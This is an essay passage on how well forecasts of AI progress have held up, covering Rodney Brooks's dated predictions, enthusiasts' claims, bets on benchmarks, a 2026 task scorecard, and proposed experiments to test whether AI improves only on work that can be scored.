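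On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall.

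Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) graded seven more of his predictions ahead of their dates, leaving 19 open, none due before 2030. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing. By his account, nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of these tasks. He had given the same date for robots that carry a parcel from a van into a house, and he has seen no plausible demonstration of that either.

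His predictions about software did less well. He expected companies to be selling a conversational agent with long-term memory by 2025, and now says he was too optimistic, because chatbots became fluent without acquiring that kind of memory. He also predicted that AI's next big thing would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would build on papers already published. Language models met both conditions, but Brooks admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing.

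A "no earlier than" prediction comes true if nothing happens, so someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have a perfect record so far. Brooks deserves more credit than such a forecaster, because many people in 2018 thought he was pessimistic and several of his misses came from expecting too much.

Brooks has also added a grade called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like the promised ones but aren't. He uses it for Waymo's driverless taxis, which get remote help from people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and sent requests for confirmation faster than staff could answer them. Brooks has a point, because companies had promised cars that wouldn't need such help. But reclassifying a success after seeing it makes it easier for a forecaster to avoid being proved wrong. He partly makes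 up for this by counting remotely assisted taxis as driverless when he judges his prediction that 50 big American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. He still expects to be right, since Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

Robots don't clearly support either reading. It is easy to check whether a robot has put a plate in a cupboard, so if easy checking were enough, the task reading should have predicted household robots early. Karpathy's conditions fit the delay better, because a robot can't make a million attempts without breaking a lot of plates. But Brooks blames much of the delay on hands, materials and force sensing. Those problems could make a robot drop plates even if it understood the task, just as numb fingers could for a person.

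### Enthusiasts' forecasts

Enthusiasts have done worse than Brooks at predicting work. Marcus recalls that Musk said in 2015 that fully self-driving cars were two years away, and that Musk made much the same prediction every year after that. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus disputed this in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and a businessman offered to raise the stake to $10 million. No such AI had appeared by Musk's date.

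Early in 2025 Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, announced that AI agents were about to bring a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, found that nothing like it happened. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent once spent fourteen minutes trying to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website. Programmers got useful agents, but Newport saw no equivalent for other kinds of work. That supports the task reading, because programs, unlike most office work, come with tests.

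Another forecast can soon be checked. *2025 in AI predictions* records Anthropic's expectation that, in late 2026 or early 2027, AI systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, and reason on their own through tasks lasting days or weeks. The mathematical results of 2026 make the part about Nobel winners look less rash, at least in mathematics. But the freelance trials, in which models struggled with professional software, make the part about interfaces look doubtful.

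### Scores and work

People who underestimated AI mostly underestimated its test scores. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered in 2022 to bet that no more than one of seven events would happen by the start of 2026. Four were test results, such as 90% on a benchmark of competition mathematics and an olympiad gold medal, and one was a very large training run. The other two were a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at near-human speed, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake in 100,000 miles.

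Both men conceded in 2023, at least two years early. One of them later commented that anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen that the predictions were poor. During the original discussion, one of the pair wrote that he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while good self-driving cars, dish-washing robots and machines that could do mathematical word problems still didn't exist. A person who can do the word problems can usually learn to drive and wash up too. Machines learned to do the word problems and then moved on to research-level mathematics, but Brooks is still waiting for a robot that can cope with a cluttered house.

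Expert panels show a similar split. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its survey that spring, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and put the date, if that happens, at 2050. This is a forecast about work, since the survey's definition of AGI requires a machine to outperform at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. We can infer from the benchmark results that the experts may be too cautious about the 2050 date as well only if success on benchmarks carries over to whole occupations, which the two sides dispute.

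Comparing Musk's forecasts with those of an expert panel is hardly fair, since he was selling cars and AI. A better comparison uses one person's forecasts of both kinds. In January 2026, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) picked an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. It gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one, then graded all ten forecasts in mid-August.

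| Field | Easier task | Result | Harder task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
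| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Those probabilities imply five expected successes by December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). With more than four months left, machines already had two clear successes, a probable one and an ambiguous one. The author found mathematics well ahead of the forecast, the two game fields a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. So this small sample doesn't simply show rapid progress on scored work and none on unscored work.

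The journal paper is the most telling case. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that proof checkers accepted, but several people told the author that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. The agents could do the work that a program can check but struggled with the writing, which a reader has to judge.

The Pokémon result supports the other reading. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable finished one of the games in about 50 hours of play. The forecast had excluded special training for the game and allowed only general-purpose software around the model, though the internet has many Pokémon guides. The Slay the Spire agents relied on software that people had highly optimised for that game, but they won only 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher.

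Planned Obsolescence reports choosing the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours machines. The author also left much of the grading to two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Their assessments of the children's party differed, and Fable's was that an AI had probably organised one somewhere without anyone reporting it.

Machines have scored higher than sceptics predicted but done less work than enthusiasts predicted, which is roughly what the task reading leads us to expect. But forecasts about work depend partly on how quickly customers buy the technology and regulators permit it, so they can fail even when the machine is capable. Someone can also be right about how capable machines are and wrong about how fast they are improving. Newport's verdict on 2025 was fair, yet the best acceptance rate on freelance projects then rose sixfold in under a year.

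### Outcomes that can't decide the matter

Suppose that in 2028 a machine organises a wedding for 100 guests and everyone is happy with it, but its developer had built thousands of simulated weddings, with made-up caterers and quarrelling relatives, and had experts write rubrics for them. As with the rubrics for medical advice, both sides would have expected the machine to succeed, so its success would give neither side a reason to change its view.

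Most progress may take this form, because companies have good reason to develop ways to score valuable work. The two readings could then continue to predict the same results until hardly any unscored work remained.

Failures can be as uninformative as successes. The low first scores on ARC-AGI-3 partly reflected how its designers chose the games, and a criterion may go unmet for decades because nobody thought trying to meet it was worth the money.

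80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The attempts it cites to measure this gap include a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Such trials are closer to what we want to know about. A shop's profits provide a score, but they take months to come in and depend on the shop's location as well as its manager.

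### Experiments that could decide it

In one possible experiment, a group with equal numbers from each side would secretly choose a kind of work that has no existing score, such as settling a dispute between two departments of a real organisation. They would deposit a description of the work with an independent body, along with what each member would conclude from a pass or a failure. Companies would submit finished models before anyone revealed the kind of work, because hiding only the individual problems isn't enough, as the first two versions of ARC showed. Professionals would do the same work under the same conditions, and judges from both sides would assess the results without knowing who had produced them. A model would pass only if most of the judges on each side rated its work as good as the professionals'.

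In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the bettor said in advance what he would conclude if machines fell well short, including that search is much harder in mathematics than in Go. Another commenter said before the medal that winning it wouldn't mean AI had beaten humans at mathematics, so that objection can't be dismissed as one invented afterward.

In *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, Besiroglu (2025) describes betting the mathematician Daniel Litt that by March 2030 AI will be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, with no detailed guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt, who bet against this, will judge the outcome. Sceptics will find it hard to dismiss his verdict if he approves a machine's paper, but if he doesn't, enthusiasts can say that he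 was judging his own bet. A panel that includes both sides should therefore judge such bets.

We would learn more from a secret test if the machine passed than if it failed. If people who hold the task reading give it a 10% chance of passing and people who hold the goalpost reading give it 60%, a pass would multiply the odds in favour of the goalpost reading by six. A failure would multiply the odds in favour of the task reading by only 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, because the goalpost side had already given failure a 40% chance. Several failures on different kinds of work would be stronger evidence, as long as they didn't all have the same cause, such as poor memory.

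The second experiment would test whether models improve at a kind of work because someone has built a way to score it. A developer would start with twenty kinds of professional work in which experts now accept about 15% of machine results, and choose ten at random. The developer would write rubrics for those ten and train a model on them, keeping rubrics and practice work for the other ten out of its training. The developer would also train an otherwise identical model on the same general data, but without any rubrics. Experts would then judge both models' work on all twenty.

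If acceptance rose to 60% for the ten kinds with rubrics and stayed near 15% for the rest, the task reading would have passed a severe test. If it rose to 60% for all twenty, but only in the model trained with rubrics, that model would have applied what it learned to fields it wasn't trained for, as the goalpost reading predicts. If the twin improved just as much, a lack of scoring would not have been what held the unscored work back. Only a company with a lot of computing power could run this experiment, so outsiders should draw the lots and choose the experts.

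The last experiment concerns goals. An organiser would collect fifty open problems from working mathematicians and fifty proposed by a machine, then mix them and remove the names. Specialists would each choose one and spend a month on it. A month of a mathematician's time is a better sign of interest than a rating out of ten, and it is too expensive for a developer to use as a training reward a million times. If the specialists chose the machine's problems as often as the human ones, and other mathematicians were still using the results five years later, choosing goals would no longer be something only people can do, at least in mathematics. The organiser should publish the machine's whole list at the end, including the problems nobody chose.
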